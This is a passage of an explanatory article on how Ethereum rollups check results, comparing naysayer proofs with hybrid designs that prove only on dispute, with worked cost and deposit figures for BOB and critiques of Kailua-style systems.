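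Looking for such bugs raises the same free-rider problem as checking results. When somebody examines Kona, every rollup that uses it benefits, so each can leave the work to the others. The Ethereum Foundation helps by paying for audits and bug bounties. Nodes that still re-execute blocks would detect a forged proof because their results would differ. If every node relied on proofs alone, a forgery could go undetected. Requiring proofs from several independent systems makes this less likely but multiplies the computation needed for proving.

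### Accepting a proof unless someone objects

Checking a proof on Ethereum is cheap compared with re-execution, but the fees add up. *Naysayer proofs* (Seres, Glaeser and Bonneau, 2024) notes that StarkEx, a rollup that uses validity proofs, has spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on checking them. The paper proposes that the contract accept each proof unchecked unless someone objects within a set time.

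An objector, or naysayer, checks the proof on its own computer and shows the contract the error. Many proofs contain long chains of hashes, and one wrong hash invalidates the proof. The naysayer points to that hash, and the contract recalculates it. For SPHINCS+, a type of digital signature designed to withstand quantum computers, the contract would compute one hash instead of hundreds, or none if nobody objects.

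This brings back the verifier's dilemma, because a naysayer earns nothing by checking a valid proof. Seres and colleagues assume that at least one honest party is ready to object, and they leave the size of deposits and the length of the challenge window to later work.

However, the expected loss from theft is much smaller than with re-execution. Suppose checking a proof costs a tenth of a cent instead of the $1 in Mamageishvili and Felten's example. The checker would still check 99.9 percent of results, but the proposer would cheat once in 1.1 billion results instead of once in 1.1 million. The expected loss would fall from 91 cents per result to less than a tenth of a cent.

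This is probably a poor bargain for a rollup like BOB, which would still pay $7,100 for the proof and save only about $19, while its users would again have to wait out the challenge window. Naysayer proofs make more sense for applications that need many expensive checks and can tolerate a delay.

### Proving only after a dispute

Other designs reduce the cost of proving by making a validity proof only when there is a dispute. Succinct offers one such design, OP Succinct Lite, alongside a version that proves every transaction. Kailua, the system in Coutinho and Teixeira's example, can work either way.

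In BOB's setup, the proposer deposits 0.5 ETH and posts the rollup's state after each of 3,600 six-block slices. If one slice is wrong, a challenger proves the correct result for that slice and wins the deposit. The challenge takes one proof, which costs about $2, instead of a dispute game with many rounds.

Coutinho and Teixeira work on Dave, a competing system from Cartesi that uses dispute games. They accept that a single honest validator can keep false results out of a hybrid rollup, but doubt it can keep the rollup running. An attacker could post 3,600 false claims per settlement, each wrong in a different slice, and force the validator to prove every block. With 14 settlements open at once, this would cost about $100,000. A validator that took 3.5 minutes per block and proved them one at a time would need about two years, though Coutinho and Teixeira say one. They also argue that hybrids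 need as long a challenge window as dispute games do, and for the same reason.

As on other optimistic rollups, the attacker could also recover its deposits by challenging itself. Coutinho and Teixeira recommend destroying half of each deposit, which would protect BOB fairly well at its present size. The attacker would lose 0.25 ETH for every $2 the validator spent on a proof, or nearly 400 times as much at ETH's January 2026 price. In their view, the attacker should lose at least 100 times what the validator spends.

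The protection weakens as a rollup grows. With 400 times BOB's throughput, a slice would cost about $800 to prove, and a hundredfold advantage would require a deposit of about $160,000. Coutinho and Teixeira give $26,000, which is correct for a single block, but a slice contains six.

The developers of Kailua and OP Succinct Lite don't seem to have published a detailed reply. One possible answer is that a rollup under attack could switch to proving everything, since both systems have a version that does this. But it would then need the full proving capacity at short notice, and Coutinho and Teixeira say these designs can't avoid that expense.

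Hybrids also do little to solve the verifier's dilemma. A validator on a hybrid rollup must still re-execute every block, as in ordinary dispute games, whereas a naysayer only has to check a proof. For BOB, re-execution costs about $12 per settlement.

These systems are still changing. L2BEAT reports that on 16 September 2026 BOB went back to a dispute system open only to approved parties, and Kailua proposals stopped. Optimism is moving towards hybrids. In its *ZK Dispute Game* design, anyone can post a result, and a body called the Guardian has time to freeze the deposits after a dispute ends. Optimism released software for such disputes on 3 December 2026, but Cryptured's *Optimism releases tools for zero-knowledge dispute proofs* (2026) cautions that the release doesn't show that withdrawals from OP Mainnet have changed.
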